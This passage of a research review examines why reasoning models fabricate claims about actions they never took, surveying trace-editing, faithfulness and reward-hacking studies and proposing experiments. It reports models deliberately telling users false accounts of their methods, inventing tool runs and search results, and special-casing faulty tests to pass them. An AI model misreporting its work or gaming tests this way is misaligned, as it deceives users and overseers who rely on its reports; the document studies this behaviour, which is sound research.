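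When o1 admitted or claimed anything, the claim was false in 123 of 126 cases, compared with 61 of 121 for o1-preview. (The accompanying text gives overall rates of 27% and 6.7%, which don't match the table.) The gap is large and in the direction Halstead and Westover predicted. But they acknowledge that o1 may have had other additional training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model.

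They suggest that the comment about the prime number made o3-mini more confident in its answer, so that a false claim about the method seemed safer. The table also complicates this explanation. The third and fourth prompts differ only in that comment, yet removing it made neither o1-preview nor o1 more truthful. o1-preview's admissions fell from 11 to 3, and o1's false claims rose from 26 to 30. With so few runs, chance could explain some of this, but the effect on o3-mini may not hold for other models.

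Halstead and Westover also consider whether the model was confused about its rules. OpenAI's rules allowed a later instruction from the user to override the one against lying, and a request to check thousands of numbers by hand might look like an invitation to pretend. Halstead and Westover expect a larger model trained on the same rules to make fewer false claims if confusion is the cause, and more if the reward is the cause. OpenAI's later models can't be used to test this, because the company began to directly reward honesty about impossible tasks.

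In Mowshowitz's collection, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, blames o3's strange hallucinations on less strict checks during training. A compiler can test a program, but nothing similar can test an answer about a café, so a grader may accept any plausible account. This fits the phone calls better than the loss of a Python tool does, although Lambert gives no evidence from o3's training.

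A direct test would train two copies of a model, giving one copy's grader a log of the tools that actually ran and the other's grader no log. Neither grader would see the reasoning trace, in keeping with OpenAI's advice against grading it. If unverifiable claims earn rewards, the copy whose grader has the log should invent fewer tool runs. A log can't show whether a model tried every number in its head, so claims like o3-mini's would remain hard to check.

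If the grader rewards a false claim in the answer itself, the fabrication need not carry over from the trace, and the trace may be more honest than the answer. In Halstead and Westover's main example, the summary of o3-mini's reasoning includes an admission that the model skipped steps, then a plan to tell the user the opposite. They chose that example because it was so blatant, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. A user quoted by Mowshowitz similarly reported that o3's visible reasoning on a hard puzzle included a plan to fabricate an answer to satisfy him. In both cases the trace identifies the claim as false, which is hard to reconcile with a habit of mistaking imagined actions for real ones.

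### Imitation of human writing

A model can also learn to report actions it never took, without any reward for doing so, by imitating human writing in which programmers often mention running code on their laptops.

o3's inventions support the idea, because people mention phone calls, private chats and question sessions when they explain how they know something. Peter Wildeford, another user in Mowshowitz's collection, found that o3 had inserted a false claim about something he had done into an email it drafted for him. People often use emails to report what they have done, and the model may have supplied a typical example. Neither a lost tool nor a false memory of the model's own reasoning explains this claim, since the invented action was the user's.

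GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't write a long trace, also invented tool use in Transluce's tests, though less often than the reasoning models. Training with ungraded traces therefore can't explain all of this behaviour. The result doesn't establish that the models were imitating human text, because OpenAI trained both further after they had learned from it. Graders may have rewarded false claims during that later training. GPT-4o may also have claimed to run code because it has a Python tool in ChatGPT, which it didn't have in the tests.

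Researchers could help separate these possibilities by testing copies of one model saved after each stage of training, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with Tülu 3 to study abstention. They could give each copy the same calculations without tools and count the invented runs. If the rate started high and barely changed, that would point to imitation. An increase during preference training would suggest that graders were favouring the claims. An increase during reinforcement learning with checkable rewards would be consistent with carry-over or with a growing tendency to always answer.

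If the reasoning models really did make more false claims than the GPT models, imitation alone doesn't explain why. Something else must have strengthened the habit or prompted it more often. Imitation is also compatible with Transluce's version of carry-over, which requires the habit to come from a source like imitation.

### Separating the causes in one model

Researchers can vary whether a model keeps its earlier reasoning, whether it has working tools and how the user words the question, all without retraining it. Testing two versions of each would require eight combinations. If the model still invents actions when it has its earlier reasoning and working tools and the question is neutral, those inventions must have another cause, such as imitation, rewards from graders or carry-over.

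Those remaining causes all affect the weights, so separating them requires retraining. One design would train four copies of a model. The answer grader would see the tool log for two of them, and training would penalize one copy in each pair for inventing actions in its trace. If uninformed graders are the only cause, giving them the log should remove the inventions from the answers, and the trace penalty should make no difference. If carry-over contributes, the penalty should make invented actions less common in answers even when the grader has no log, including in answers whose own traces contain no invention.

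## What happens to the answer when the reasoning is edited?

To test whether fabrication carries over into the answer, researchers can stop a trace partway through, then add, delete or correct a step and let the model continue. The question and the weights stay the same, so a change in how often the model gives a false answer must come from the edit.

### Measuring the effect of an edit

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. A model working on 17 × 24 has written "17 × 20 is 340". Researchers add a false step, "17 × 4 is 78", which leads to 418, and have the model continue 100 times from there. They also have it continue 100 times from "17 × 20 is 340" with nothing added. Suppose 30 of the edited traces and 2 of the unedited ones end in the answer 418. The effect of the edit is the difference between the two probabilities:

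$$P(418 \mid \text{false step added}) - P(418 \mid \text{no edit}) = 0.30 - 0.02 = 0.28$$

The unedited continuations are needed for comparison because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. If 25 of them had ended in 418 anyway, the 30 wrong answers after the edit would amount to an effect of only 5 points. More attempts also make the estimate more precise. With 100 continuations of each kind, the margin of error on the 28-point effect is about 9 points either way, but with 10 of each it would be about 30.

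Some studies instead use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Repeating the unedited run then gives the same answer, so one edited run is enough to show that the edit had an effect. But a harmless change of wording can also change what the model writes next. To show that the falsehood itself mattered, researchers would have to do a separate run with a true sentence, such as "17 × 4 is 68", in the same place.

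### Planted mistakes

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, gave models a bad start and measured how well they recovered. They mainly tested five distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on maths, science and coding problems. At the start of each trace they put one of four kinds of text:

- rambling that contained no information about the problem
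- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly different version of the question
- a wrong solution to the right question, written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family

When the models reasoned from scratch, their average accuracy was above 70%. All four kinds of text lowered it. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy, a drop that would take a model from 75% to 6%.

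Even the rambling lowered accuracy, although it included no false statement about the problem, so some of the drop can come from the interruption itself. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of propagation, because a model that answers wrongly after reading a wrong solution may have reached a different wrong answer from the planted one.

The models often continued a line of reasoning that they could recognize as useless. When Yang and colleagues asked them directly, the larger models identified almost all of the irrelevant reasoning. But when the researchers read 30 of the 70B model's failures after a short irrelevant opening, the model had carried on with the wrong topic in 28. In 29 of the 30, it paused to re-check its work at least once, but it checked only the irrelevant reasoning.

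Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the planted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when that text was a wrong solution or full-length reasoning about a similar question. The models still reached at most about half of their original accuracy. A general instruction to look for mistakes had almost no effect.

These were severe edits. The wrong solutions were complete attempts that ended in an answer, so the results don't show how much harm one false sentence would do.

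### Corrections that don't rescue the answer

Researchers can also correct a mistake that a model made on its own. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, using questions about Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that define internet standards. An RFC's title, date and contents are public, so the researchers could check the model's claims about it.

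The researchers took 40 traces that led to hallucinated answers and located the first incorrect fact in each. OpenAI's o3 then wrote a correction in the style of the model's own thinking, with phrases such as "Hmm". The researchers inserted it before, at or after the mistake, cut off the rest of the trace and had a 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model continue. Two experts read each result, and a third settled any remaining disagreement.

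The model accepted 71.83% of the edits, but only 22.5% reversed the hallucination. If both figures are shares of the same edits, then for at least 49% of the edits, the model accepted the change and still gave an answer with a factual error. Yu and colleagues therefore treat accepting a correction and reaching the right outcome as separate results.

In one of the paper's examples, the model accepted the correction and dropped a false claim, but other errors remained in the trace and the answer was still wrong. Lu and colleagues counted a hallucination as persisting if the new answer contained any factual error, so the 22.5% probably understates how often the corrected claim itself disappeared. Corrections near the start of the trace had more influence than later ones.

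The figure may also overstate the effect of the corrections, because the researchers don't describe continuing the same traces unedited. They built their set of hallucinations from questions on which at least four out of five sampled answers were wrong, so up to a fifth of the answers could have been right without any correction. If the unedited rate were 10%, for instance, the corrections would have added only 12.5 points. Switching to a smaller model could also have changed some answers, because the full DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original traces.

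The researchers also inserted false facts into 30 traces that had led to correct answers. In one of their examples, the false fact appeared in the answer. In another, the model accepted it but dropped it a few steps later, and in a third, the model rejected it immediately. A model can therefore accept a false statement in its trace without including it in the final answer.

### Changing the trace's conclusion

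The last lines of a trace should be the easiest part for a model to carry into its answer. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by adding a different conclusion to finished traces. They added either a bare statement that another option was correct or an argument for it, then checked whether the model's answer matched the new conclusion.

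The table covers four of the six models and shows the percentage of answers that matched when the model was free to explain its answer. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and the MMLU questions test facts about the world.

| Model | GPQA, bare statement | GPQA, with argument | MMLU, bare statement | MMLU, with argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 7B | 23.1% | 19.7% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
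| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 32B | 17.4% | 42.8% | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 14.5% | 28.1% | 41.9% | 58.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 17.3% | 21.5% | 9.8% | 12.1% |

The rate at which answers follow their traces ranges from about 10% to 90%, so no single figure can describe it. The distilled models followed the new conclusion much more often on the factual questions than on the science questions, but QwQ-32B mostly did not follow it on either. These figures come from traces written by other models, and some rates changed considerably when a model continued its own trace.

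The models often reasoned further in the answer itself, and this could change their conclusion. When Xiong and colleagues made them answer without explaining first, the 32B distilled model followed the bare statement on 40.5% of the science questions, up from 17.4%.

Letting models explain before answering also gave them a chance to invent support for an answer. In one example, QwQ-32B had to choose a percentage for a question about people in Tunisia in 2018, and the edited trace ended by choosing 39%. When the model had to answer immediately, it chose 39% and then explained that the other options were inconsistent with the reported data. When it could explain first, it cited a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, ruled out 39% as inconsistent with the data for Tunisia, and chose 24%.

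The two accounts of the data can't both be true, so the model fabricated at least one of them. The paper prints only the end of the trace, so an earlier part may have suggested either account. But both answers followed the same trace, so copying from it can't fully explain why they gave opposite accounts.

Xiong and colleagues also inserted false steps earlier in the trace, such as a list of the multiple-choice options with the letters swapped. They scored a response as faithful if the model explicitly corrected the step and kept its conclusion, or followed the step and changed its conclusion to match. On the science questions with swapped options, the 32B distilled model's responses were faithful 46.4% of the time when the false step was worded as ordinary reasoning, and 62.9% of the time when it was worded as a re-check of earlier work.

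"I ran this in Python to be sure" also reads as a re-check, so a model may pay more attention to it than to an ordinary sentence. The score doesn't show whether the model would accept the claim, though, because a model can count as faithful whether it rejects a false step or adopts it.

### Do outcome rewards tie the answer to the trace?

The available comparisons suggest that reinforcement learning makes answers follow their traces less closely, which would make propagation less common. Skywork-OR1-32B's developers trained the 32B distilled DeepSeek-R1 model further, using reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Averaged over all of Xiong and colleagues' tests of changed conclusions, the share of answers that followed the trace fell after this training from 40.8% to 29.9% on science questions and from 81.8% to 49.6% on factual ones.

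Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, found a similar pattern with a different edit. They had o3 write flawed reasoning for 7,186 problems in seven areas, including maths, code and law, and put it at the start of the trace in 12 open models. They counted a response as faithful only if it met three conditions:

- Without the flawed reasoning, the model's reasoning and answer took a consistent position.
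- With the flawed reasoning, its position also stayed consistent, or the model identified the flaw that made it change its mind.
- The flawed reasoning changed the model's position in either its later reasoning or its answer.

By this measure, 49.7% of the responses were unfaithful. The most common failure was inconsistency after the edit. In what Han and colleagues call a silent correction, for example, the model abandons the planted error and gives the right answer without mentioning the error, so the trace doesn't explain the answer. The 49.7% figure doesn't measure how often the flawed reasoning carried over into the answer, or how often it had no effect.

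The researchers also compared versions of the same model from different stages of training. The table shows the percentage of responses that were faithful.

| Model | Base | SFT-only | RL-only | SFT+RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | 59.3% | 60.1% | 58.7% | 46.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 65.9% | 61.4% | – | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning (RL) after imitation training (SFT) lowered the score by 13.8 points for MiMo-7B and 10.5 points for Olmo-3-7B. RL without imitation hardly changed MiMo-7B's score, so the reward alone may not be responsible for the drop. Han and colleagues counted only cases where the planted reasoning opposed the answer the model would otherwise have given. For MiMo-7B, 69% of problems met that condition with the base version and 54% with the RL-only version, so their scores cover different sets of problems. The shares were close for the SFT-only and SFT+RL versions.

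Han and colleagues suggest that imitation directly teaches a model to produce a trace and answer that cohere, whereas the usual rewards score only the format and the result. Their finding fits Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues' evidence that training on outcome rewards can make answers depend less on the trace. It also weakens the simple account that rewarding only the answer produces false traces, which the answer then repeats. A model that often departs from its trace without explanation would repeat fewer of the trace's errors in its answer but contradict the trace more often.

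### Edits in the model's own words

Models may handle inserted text differently from their own. In *RFEval*, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral-Small often departed from the planted reasoning as soon as they began to write, which they might not do with their own mistakes. The wrong solutions that Yang and colleagues planted are closer to the tested models' own writing, since a smaller model from the same family wrote them.

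Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided the problem by having the model write both versions. For each sentence in a trace, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so the model had to replace it. They then excluded replacements that meant much the same as the original, because replacing "17 × 4 is 68" with "four times 17 makes 68" would not show whether that step matters.

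They measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of answers:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer without the sentence}) \,\|\, p(\text{answer with it})\,\big]$$

This measure is zero if the answer distributions are the same and grows as they differ. Unlike the difference in the probability of 418, it covers every possible answer, but it doesn't show whether the sentence made the model more or less accurate.

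Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, one right and one wrong for each of ten maths problems. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt affected the answer more than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. One likely reason is that a model that loses a calculation can redo it.

Deleting a fabrication from a trace may not remove its influence, because the model can write it again. If a model wrongly believes that a book came out in 1962, and researchers delete the date, the model may restate it two sentences later and give the same answer. A small effect would then show that this one sentence wasn't necessary, not that the false belief was harmless. Researchers who delete a claim to have run Python would likewise have to check whether the model repeats it before answering.

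In one trace, a model corrected its own error before giving its final answer. It was asked how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It first headed toward 20, because each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits. But the leading 6 is 0110 in binary, and its first zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19.

Over sentences 6 to 12, the continuations became less and less likely to end in the right answer. In sentence 13, the model switched to converting the number to decimal first, and the chance of a right answer rose sharply. It got 19, which conflicted with the earlier 20, then checked its arithmetic and found the missing zero. The false 20 stayed in the trace but did not carry over into the final answer, because the model had worked the problem out another way.

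### Answers fixed by something outside the trace

An edit may have little effect because the trace didn't determine the answer. Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by editing the question rather than the trace, adding a hint that pointed to one of the options, such as a remark that an expert favoured it. If a model switched to that option, the hint had influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

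In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare two things, then asked the same question with the order reversed, without adding any hint. Models sometimes answered yes both times, which can't be right, and gave a plausible argument for each answer. A tendency to say yes, or something else that the arguments left out, seems to have determined the answers.

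Xiong and colleagues object that hint experiments don't test whether the answer depends on the trace. A model could be influenced by a hint without mentioning it and still need the rest of its reasoning to reach the answer. Changing the trace shows how much the written reasoning adds, which complements the evidence from hint experiments that something outside the trace matters.

### Invented actions

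None of the editing studies reviewed here inserted a false claim of having run code into the reasoning and then checked whether the answer repeated it. Most would have missed any repetition, because they scored only a multiple-choice option, a number or a working program.

The nearest case is a naturally occurring one that Lu and colleagues found. They asked DeepSeek-R1 which document RFC 3866 had replaced. The model had no search results, but in its trace it describes what a search would return, including a quotation from the top result with a made-up author and title. It then takes the quotation as confirmation that RFC 3866 only updated RFC 2822, and concludes that RFC 3866 replaced nothing. RFC 3866 is actually about language tags in a directory protocol.

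The model might have reached the same wrong conclusion without the invented search, because the false title and the link to RFC 2822 were both already in the trace. Researchers could help to settle this by continuing the trace 100 times with the search result deleted and 100 times with it kept, then comparing the conclusions.

A direct test of the Python claim would use a trace that correctly reaches 408. Researchers would add "I ran this in Python and it printed 408" to one copy and "I multiplied it again by hand and got 408" to another, and leave a third unedited. They would then ask the model for its answer and how it checked the result. They would measure the share of answers that claim a Python run rather than the share that are correct, since nearly all of them should give 408.

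Propagation would explain the claim if it were common only after the trace with the Python sentence. If it were just as common after the other two traces, it would have another cause. Editing the traces could not show whether that cause was carry-over, because the same weights produce every continuation.

A large effect wouldn't show that reinforcement learning had taught the model to rely on its trace, either. Han and colleagues found the base version of MiMo-7B faithful in 59.3% of the cases they counted, and a response could be faithful only if the planted reasoning had changed the model's position. Earlier text therefore often influenced this model before its developers trained it with imitation or reinforcement learning.

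Outside researchers would also struggle to run the test on o3, the model that claimed to have used a laptop. Yang and colleagues could not edit the traces of OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because developers offer these models only through their own services. Han and colleagues report that such services may also verify a trace's signature, which makes altered reasoning hard to submit. When they put the flawed reasoning into the conversation instead, models often treated it as something the user had written.

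## Does training on flawed reasoning change the answers a model gives?

To test carry-over from training directly, researchers have to train a model on flawed reasoning that ends in good answers, then check whether its own answers get worse. Editing a trace can't show what a model learned in training because it doesn't change the model's weights.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) came close to testing this question in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They trained models on responses whose final answers were all honest but whose traces often discussed how to satisfy a faulty test. Some of the models cheated more afterwards.

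### Honest answers after suspicious reasoning

The task was to write short programs. Each problem came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so the only way to pass every test is to add a special case for that input. The researchers counted this as cheating.

The researchers first had GPT-4o-mini solve the problems under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and that it would get no reward otherwise. Under this prompt the model cheated 28% of the time. They sampled ten responses per problem to find honest ones, then used a language model and manual checks to remove any remaining cheats, which left 146 responses. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these responses without the system prompt.

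The prompt had affected the traces. A language model classified 50% of them as mentioning a test case, 32% as stating an intention to pass the tests and 20% as identifying one of the tests as incorrect. In one example, the program had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The trace includes a note of the error, a possible workaround and a decision to implement the correct logic first, and the program that follows is correct.

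Another published sample is a think–answer mismatch. The program had to return the largest of three numbers, and the trace ends with a plan to return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the wrong test. The program does not implement this plan and returns the largest number. Because the filter checked only the program, training reinforced the plan to cheat along with the correct code.

The researchers tested the trained models on new problems of the same kind. They also trained some models with the original prompt left in place and others only on cheating responses.

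| Answers in the training data | Cheating prompt during training | Cheating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | Kept | Lower than before training |
| All honest | Removed | Significantly higher than before training |
| All cheating | Kept | Slightly higher than with honest answers and no prompt |
| All cheating | Removed | Highest |

They then trained other OpenAI models on the honest responses from GPT-4o-mini. With the prompt removed, GPT-4o cheated more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot, cheated less. But every model cheated more after training without the prompt than after training with it.

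### What the coding experiment leaves open

Readers of the post asked whether the traces were so suspicious that the result was unsurprising. Azarbal replied that most were not. Of ten she picked at random, two were as suspicious as the published examples, one was borderline and seven looked innocent. This makes the effect more striking but also makes it less certain that the suspicious sentences caused it.

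Another objection was that the judge might have missed some cheating programs in the training data. Azarbal had read many of the 146 responses herself, and found and removed two or three that the judge missed. The researchers had also seen the effect in an earlier multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picked one of two programs and they needed no judge to tell which one cheated.

The system prompt is harder to rule out as the cause. A model trained on text it wrote under a prompt, with the prompt removed, can learn to behave as if the prompt were always there. The request to cheat in this prompt may have affected even the honest programs in ways that no reader would notice. Researchers call the transfer of a trait through apparently unrelated data subliminal learning, and it works mainly between copies of the same model. The effect also appeared in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models,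 which suggests that subliminal learning wasn't the whole cause, although the researchers think it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

Training on the programs without the traces would show how much the traces contributed to the rise in cheating. If cheating still rose, the traces could not be the main cause. Several readers suggested this experiment, and Azarbal agreed that it would be very informative.

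The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model trains on its responses under the same prompt that produced them. The closest match in the experiment was the training that kept the prompt, which reduced cheating. Azarbal and colleagues say that swapping prompts is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat. They are concerned more generally that any training that makes a model reason more about cheating might make it cheat more, however well the grader catches cheating.

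Even if the traces were the cause, the answers may have changed through propagation. Training may have taught the model to think about passing the tests, and that thinking may then have influenced its programs. One reader suggested this, and it would explain why GPT-4.1 cheated less, because a model that already thinks about cheating would learn little from the traces and more from the honest programs. To show carry-over in the strict sense, the researchers would have had to find that cheating also rose after traces that never considered it.

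Cheating also differs from fabrication. A special case in a program is visible to anyone who reads the code, and it isn't a false statement about what the model did. The experiment is good evidence that filtering answers doesn't stop the reasoning from affecting later behaviour, but weaker evidence that a model would learn this way to claim it ran Python code when it hadn't.

### Nonsense traces and idle traces

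Training on flawed traces doesn't always make answers worse. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) describes small transformers trained from scratch on problems that a formal solver can check. Some models trained on the solver's correct steps, and others on corrupted traces whose steps had nothing to do with the problem they accompanied. The two groups performed about equally well, and the models trained on corrupted traces did better on problems unlike those in training. Both kinds of trace helped, since models trained on solutions alone did much worse.

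Models trained only on traces with valid steps still produced invalid steps, sometimes in traces that ended in a correct solution.

This is evidence against the idea that every falsehood in a trace carries over into the answer. But the solutions in the training data were always correct, and their formal format could not include a sentence about how the model found them. The corrupted steps also gave the model nothing to apply to the problem. In the coding experiment, by contrast, the traces were relevant to the task, and a model can act on a plan to pass a faulty test.

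Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found something similar with reinforcement learning. They measured how much answers depend on traces, and also whether a trace contains enough information to work out the answer. For the second measure, they removed the answer from the trace and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. If GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times, the trace counted as sufficient. Sufficiency fell during training on 17 of the 40 tasks, so grading only the answer can change the trace.

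In a matrix-manipulation task, for example, the model became more accurate while its traces shrank to vague plans that left out the intermediate results. The researchers also trained the model to answer directly, with no trace. On tasks where traces had ended up neither important nor sufficient, the model learned about as well or better without them.

This pattern doesn't hold for all 40 tasks. Where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, traces reliably became more important and more sufficient, so errors in them would have had more opportunity to affect the answer. The researchers also raised both measures by adding an extra reward, without lowering accuracy.

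### Calls to tools that don't exist

*The Reasoning Trap* tests behavior closer to invented actions. Its researchers wrote requests that called for 296 different tools, such as a restaurant address lookup, and sent them to models that didn't have the tool needed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, claimed to have used the restaurant tool and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville.

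In the most informative test, they trained two versions of this model with the same data, reward and settings. One had to write a trace before calling a tool, and the other called tools directly. The table shows how often each version hallucinated when it had no tools and when it had only an irrelevant one. The last column shows the average reward on the training task.

| Version | No tools | Irrelevant tool | Reward |
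|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without a trace | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with a trace | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Without a reasoning trace, the rise in the first column is small enough to be due to chance. With a trace, the model hallucinated on nine out of ten requests. The researchers conclude that the increase is most closely associated with the reasoning, not with reinforcement learning in general.

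We would expect this result from carry-over, but other explanations also fit it. The version with a trace also learned the task much better. Every training problem came with the tools needed to solve it, so calling a tool was always right, and that version may have learned more thoroughly to always call one. Comparing the two versions at the same reward, such as when each had just reached 0.28, would help separate the effect of the trace from the effect of learning more.

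The experiment also varied whether the model wrote a trace, not whether the trace was truthful. Real software ran the tool calls during training and returned real results. The model may still have made false statements in its traces, but nobody counted them or trained a comparison model with a penalty for them.

The hallucination rate also covers more than invented actions. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, counted an answer as a hallucination if the model called the missing tool, claimed that it existed or answered the question anyway. A model that calls a missing tool has made a mistake, but it fabricates only when it reports a result. The requests with no tools available also named the tool the user wanted, which encourages a model that tends to agree with users to act as if the tool exists.

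The model's mistaken belief about which tools it had doesn't seem to fully explain the behaviour. When the researchers told the model not to use tools it hadn't been given, the rate of this behaviour with no tools available fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and fabricated responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the reward on the original task fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

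Comparisons between released models show a difference in the same direction but are less controlled. With no tools available, DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated on 17.6% of requests and DeepSeek-V3 on 10.8%. The rate for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 was 1.0% in its ordinary version and 4.4% in its reasoning version. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3-8B, without changing its weights, raised the rate only from 4.1% to 5.4%, or about four more responses out of 296.

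The researchers also looked for the cause inside the model they had trained on maths alone. They measured how similar its internal activity was before and after training, with 1 meaning identical. For maths questions the similarity stayed above 0.9, but for tool requests it fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. Training on one kind of problem had altered how the model processed another. Neither this change nor the rise in hallucinations shows whether the trace or the answer was responsible.

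### Rewards for true statements in the trace

If ungraded traces cause fabrication, grading them for truth should reduce it. Li and Ng tried this with Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO). For questions that came with Wikipedia passages, a verification model scored each sentence of the trace as +1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores became part of the response's reward.

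FSPO also changes the advantage of individual sentences, whereas ordinary training gives every sentence in a response the same advantage. The table shows how FSPO changes a sentence's advantage when the response has an advantage of +1 or −1.

| Sentence in the trace | Response at +1 | Response at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Passages support it | +1 | +1 |
| Passages neither support nor contradict it | +1 | −1 |
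| Passages contradict it | −1 | −1 |

Training therefore discourages a false fact even when the response scores well overall. But no Wikipedia passage could support or contradict "I ran this in Python", so that sentence belongs in the middle row, and FSPO would treat it almost exactly as ordinary training does.

Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 maths problems. The model's score on HaluEval rose from 48.0% to 83.0%, and its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. The HaluEval figure makes the improvement look larger than it was, because the untrained model did no better than chance on the test's two-option questions.

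A fairer comparison is between FSPO and a copy of the model trained on the same mixture of questions but rewarded only for its answers. FSPO did better on HaluEval, and its traces contained more supported statements. Its responses were about as long as the copy's. This is the best available evidence that checking statements in the trace can improve the answer.

The check did more than penalise false statements, though. It also rewarded true ones, which may have taught the model to recall relevant facts, and it gave feedback on questions where every answer was wrong, from which a model learns nothing in ordinary training. FSPO also beat the answer-only copy on maths problems, although the check covered only the factual questions. Better feedback could explain that gain more easily than a reduced habit of stating false facts could.

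More checked data didn't always help, either. HaluEval scores improved when Li and Ng increased the number of factual questions from 1,000 to 2,000, but were mediocre with 4,000 and 8,000.

Later methods have similar limits as tests of carry-over. *KnowRL* (2025) combines a reward for facts in the trace with rewards for format and correct answers, then gives the whole response one advantage. The penalty for a false statement in the trace therefore also makes the answer less likely, so a change in the answers needn't have come from the trace. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) argues that earlier methods don't penalize unfaithful steps precisely enough. It describes FSPO as averaging scores across steps, which is true of FSPO's reward but omits its adjustments to individual sentences. The paper's own method gives small reasoning models a signal for each step, but it addresses steps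 that stray from the source material, not false reports of actions.

### The missing experiment

No study described here varies only whether training penalizes invented actions in the trace. The following design would do so. It uses the randomly assigned rewards that Yu and colleagues propose in their survey, with several random seeds for each setting.

Researchers would start with one open model and count how often it invents actions before any reinforcement learning. They would then train copies on calculations and factual questions, with a working Python tool for half of them and no tool for the rest. A log would record every real run. The reward for the answer would depend only on the result, not on claims in the explanation.

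The copies would differ in two ways:

- **Credit for abstaining.** As in Wei and colleagues' experiment, "I don't know" would earn 0 in half of the copies and −1, the same as a wrong answer, in the others.
- **A check on the trace.** In half of the copies, a checker would compare each claimed action in the trace with the log and penalize false claims. The penalty would apply only to the words of the false claim, because a penalty on the whole response would also train the answer.

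Copies without the check would receive the same number of penalties, but on randomly chosen harmless sentences. Otherwise the checked copies would get more feedback during training, which is one reason FSPO's results are hard to interpret.

Five seeds for each of the four combinations would make 20 training runs, ten checked and ten unchecked. If runs with identical settings typically differ by about 3 percentage points in how often they invent actions, a difference of more than about 3 points between the checked and unchecked averages would be unlikely to arise by chance. With only one run of each kind, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

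Researchers would test every copy on new problems, with and without Python, and ask it for the answer and how it checked that answer. They would then ask a follow-up question about the method, with the earlier trace either kept or removed. The main measure would be the share of answers that claim an action the log does not show.

To rule out propagation, researchers could borrow a method from the trace-editing studies: give every copy the same finished traces, all free of false claims, and have it write only the answer. This would work better than counting only the answers whose own traces contain no invention. The check would change which problems end up with clean traces, so the checked and unchecked copies would no longer be compared on similar problems.

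A further ten runs would use separate weights for the trace and the answer. One set would generate the trace, and the other would take the trace as input and generate the answer. Each set would be trained only on the text it generated. The answer could still repeat a false claim from the trace, but a habit learned in the trace could no longer affect the answer through shared weights. Half of these runs would include the trace check, and none would give credit for abstaining.

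### What the possible results would mean

The made-up numbers below show the pattern each explanation predicts if it is the only cause. Each is the percentage of answers with an invented action after the shared clean traces, without Python and without credit for abstaining. The assumed rate before training is 8%, except in the propagation row, where the model never invents an action after a clean trace.

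| Explanation | Shared weights, no check | Shared weights, check | Separate weights, no check | Separate weights, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over: training strengthens the habit | 14 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Carry-over: training fails to remove the habit | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Propagation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guessing incentives | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Missing context | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Under both versions of carry-over, the check should reduce inventions only when the trace and answer share weights. Without the check, the rate of inventions should stay at its starting level under Transluce's version and, only if weights are shared, rise under the stronger version.

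If fabrications propagate from the trace to the answer, they should appear in answers only after the model's own traces, and the check should reduce them there with either arrangement of weights. The last two rows of the table look alike, but the other conditions would distinguish them. Giving credit for abstaining should reduce false claims if guessing incentives cause them, while restoring Python or the earlier trace should reduce them if the cause is missing context.

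Real results would probably combine several of these patterns. The check could also backfire in the way OpenAI fears, by teaching the model to keep invented runs out of its trace while still claiming them in its answer. This might raise the rate after clean traces, a result not included in any of the rows.

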